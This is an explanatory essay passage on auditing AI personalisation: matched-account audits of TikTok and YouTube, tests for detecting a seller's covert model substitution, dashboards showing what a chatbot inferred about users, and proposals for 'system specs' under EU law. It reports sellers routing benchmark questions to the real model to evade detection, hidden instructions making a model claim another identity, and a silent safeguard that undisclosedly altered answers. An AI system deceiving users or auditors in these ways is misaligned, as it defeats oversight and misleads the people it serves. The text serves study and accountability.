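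Whether users solved their problem would be a better outcome to measure than complaints or daily use, neither of which would reveal a quick, convincing answer that was wrong. The operator could find this out by asking a sample of users from each group. If 60% succeed without the change and 65% with it, the experiment needs about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should include people who later switched the setting back, because leaving out those who disliked the change would make it look better than it was.

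The operator can't assign the adult version at random to test age limits, but it can compare accounts just above the threshold with accounts just below it. If the threshold is 20%, users who scored 19% and 21% are probably much alike, so a difference in their outcomes is mostly due to the restriction. This method doesn't show how the restriction affects someone who scored 90%.

### Matched accounts

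People outside the company usually have no access to its logs, but they can create accounts that differ in one respect and compare how the system treats them. For example, a researcher could have the same conversations from 40 new accounts, but add a mention of algebra homework on 20 of them. Suppose the system gives the version for teenagers to eight of those 20 accounts and to one of the others. If mentioning the homework had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

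In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this method on TikTok. They had an account watch videos about one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts. The copies were due to receive about the same share of videos on that topic as the original, which suggests that TikTok treated them alike. The researchers could then make each copy behave differently.

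In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The button worked, but users have to long-press a video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

The researchers also tested whether the effect lasted, in 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. In 11 of the runs where the account had only skipped videos, the topic returned significantly more than it did for a matched account that kept skipping. The same happened in five runs where the account had pressed "Not interested". A person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind and would want the feed to respond, but someone who is trying to stop gambling would want the earlier instruction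 to count for more.

Audit results can go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits more than three years later, which took about nine months of work in total. They found that watching videos influenced recommendations most, whereas an earlier audit had found that following an account did. Small changes in the simulated users' behaviour, or a different way of measuring the results, could also lead to different conclusions. Every test of this kind needs a measure of ordinary variation, which they got by running some pairs of identical accounts.

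When Mosnar and colleagues later requested their bots' data from TikTok, they found signs that the recommender had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. Without that data, they might have concluded that liking a video has little effect on what TikTok recommends. An audit of a chat assistant could go wrong in a similar way, because a batch of new accounts sending nearly identical messages may look suspicious, and the system may treat them differently from ordinary users.

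### Detecting a different model

An outsider may also want to know which model wrote an answer. Researchers have mostly studied this question for companies that sell access to openly available models, since a dishonest seller could save money by using a cheaper model for some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of catching such a seller:

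- Asking the model what it is often revealed its family, such as Gemma, but questions about its size or whether it was a compressed version got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.
- Classifiers that looked at writing style were right about 50% of the time when they had to tell a model from a compressed copy of itself, which is no better than guessing.
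- A statistical comparison of many answers could detect some compressed models, but failed when the seller used the compressed copy for only 20% of requests.
- Benchmark scores for a model and its compressed copy were often nearly the same. A seller could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.
- Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each word gave a stronger signal, but many sellers don't reveal them.

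Cai and colleagues saw more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it ran, though the seller has to agree to install it. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%, but the first word took 16% longer to appear.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a better test that uses only the text of the answers. The test accounts for the fact that an honest seller's answers can differ from those of the auditor's own copy of the model because the seller uses different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

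The auditor sends about 200 prompts and uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. For token $t$ of an answer, let $s_t$ be how surprising it is to the model, $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of that surprise. All three depend on the assumed temperature $T$. The score for the whole answer is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

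The auditor then picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. This removes much of the effect of the seller's settings, which shift all the answers together. An answer from another model will often still stand out. The test counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. The auditor sets this limit by running the real model with 16 to 19 different settings that an honest seller might use.

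Mei and colleagues checked the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and none set off false alarms in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often the test caught a seller who swapped in another model for some requests.

| Advertised model and answer length | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 10% swapped, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
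| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are for 200 requests, except in the last column. The test is good at spotting a model from another family but can miss the previous version of the same model. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees, and the analysis took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

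The test can raise an alarm about a service that isn't cheating. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every request triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 produced an answer.

The simulated sellers swapped models at random, but a classifier switches models for particular people or topics, so an auditor who asks ordinary questions may never trigger it. Anthropic expected the silent safeguard in Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random batch of 200 requests would have had about a 6% chance of including an affected one.

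### Showing people what a system inferred

Showing users the system's guesses about them is another way to find mistakes, because users know things about themselves that no auditor can look up. TalkTuner displayed the model's current guesses beside the conversation, each with a confidence percentage. Users could change a guess and have the model answer again.

Nineteen people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%), but eight men and 11 women are too few to establish the size of the gap.

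One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The classification was wrong, but it explained the suggestions. When he set his social class to low, the model cut his trip to the Maldives from ten days to eight. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

When a dashboard showed people the chatbot's guesses about them, they trusted the chatbot more if the guesses were right, but often trusted it less after discovering stereotypes. That loss of trust was reasonable. A company that judged the dashboard by whether it increased trust might remove it for revealing a real problem. Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing how the model classified them. Most participants were students or researchers.

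Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied a wider range of guesses. They built a tool that drew inferences from people's exported ChatGPT conversations and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 inferences about themselves. They considered 77% accurate and were generally more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

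The researchers' own tool made the inferences, so the 77% figure isn't an error rate for ChatGPT. Participants also chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool chose the rest because they were sensitive. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the figure. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it treated a single request as a lasting habit. Users can recognise mistakes like these much more easily when they can see the original message.

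An audit that checked only whether each inference was accurate would miss some of participants' objections. They gave low comfort ratings to 15 inferences they considered accurate, as well as to 22 they considered inaccurate. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but less so with advertisers using it (2.58) or outside tools acting on it (2.34).

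Monteiro and colleagues recommend that users be able to correct false inferences, restrict who can use true ones, and let temporary ones expire. For example, a user who once asked about wheelchair ramps for a visiting relative may want that detail to expire after the visit.

### Do correction buttons work?

A button for correcting a system's guesses is of little use if pressing it changes nothing. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky tested YouTube's response to such corrections for Mozilla's 2022 report *Does this button work?*. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The button did nothing for a control group, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize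 your feed*. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same kinds of feedback with simulated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations. The two studies' results differed most for "Not interested", which was least effective for Mozilla's volunteers and most effective for the simulated accounts.

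| Feedback | Unwanted recommendations prevented for Mozilla's volunteers | Fall in homepage videos on the topic for simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Dislike" on a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |

Both results could be right. The simulated accounts rejected one topic persistently and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then watch similar ones. Mozilla also looked only for videos similar to a rejected one, while the simulation counted any video on the topic. Even in the simulation, no kind of feedback significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a video. The simulation probably shows what the buttons can do under ideal conditions, and Mozilla's figures are closer to what people get in practice.

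In a survey that Liu and colleagues weighted to represent American adults who use YouTube, 44% didn't know that the platform's "Not interested" option existed.

A chat assistant's memory controls need tests with both matched accounts and volunteers. Researchers could give two accounts the same history, delete a stored preference from one, and check for several weeks whether the assistant's answers to that account still reflect the preference. They should then repeat the test with volunteers, who may mention the subject again and cause the assistant to store the preference a second time.

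### Commitments that cover the whole system

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that these documents aren't enough, because a company can change a model's answers after training by adding a classifier or a hidden instruction, or by altering the model's internal activity. The constitution says Claude should be open about any way it isn't helping fully, but the silent safeguard in Fable 5 worked against that even though the constitution hadn't changed.

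Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that change answers under certain conditions. It also proposes that companies extend their commitments to the deployed system, either by stating that the existing document covers it or by writing a separate "system spec". An employee who discovered a hidden intervention would then have good grounds to report it publicly.

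The proposal rightly applies the promise to the whole system, since users receive answers from that system and not from the model alone. It also allows safeguards against misuse, because a company could disclose that a restriction exists without revealing its threshold.

It is unclear what would count as an intervention, because almost every inferred setting alters answers, from a router's choice of model to a stored preference for short replies. A company could disclose all of this by saying that it "may personalise responses", but that would tell users very little. A useful system spec would list each setting that can change without the user's instruction, the kinds of signals that can change it, how long the change lasts, whether the user is notified, and how to reverse it.

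An outside auditor could then compare the spec with the decision records, for instance by checking whether 400 randomly chosen changes came with the promised notice. That would catch careless breaches, but not an intervention the company kept out of its records. Forethought points out that hidden changes could target a political party or even one person, and a random sample or a set of matched accounts would probably miss them. The public would then depend mainly on whistleblowers. Forethought calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

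### What EU law requires

Mosnar and colleagues could request their bots' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which generally includes what the company has inferred. People can also have inaccurate data corrected and object to some kinds of profiling.

The GDPR limits when a company can make fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The company must usually let the person contest such a decision and have a human review it. Choosing a faster model for a question about a film almost certainly isn't significant enough for these rules to apply, but it's harder to say whether placing an adult in a version for teenagers is.

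Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice bear on upstream classifiers. In 2023 it held that calculating a probability about someone can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the result. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a decision was made, and suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. An operator that can replay a decision with different signals should find it easier to give that kind of explanation.

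The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a version of those recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, and pay for independent audits. Legislators had services like TikTok and YouTube in mind, and how much of the law applies to a chat assistant depends on how regulators classify it.

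Some of these rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to reduce companies' costs of complying with EU rules. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval to changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes to the GDPR aren't law yet, so the existing GDPR still applies. The member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data.

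Critics worry that the new rules would make data misuse harder to uncover. Turki (2026), listed under *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site Netzpolitik, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights at work.
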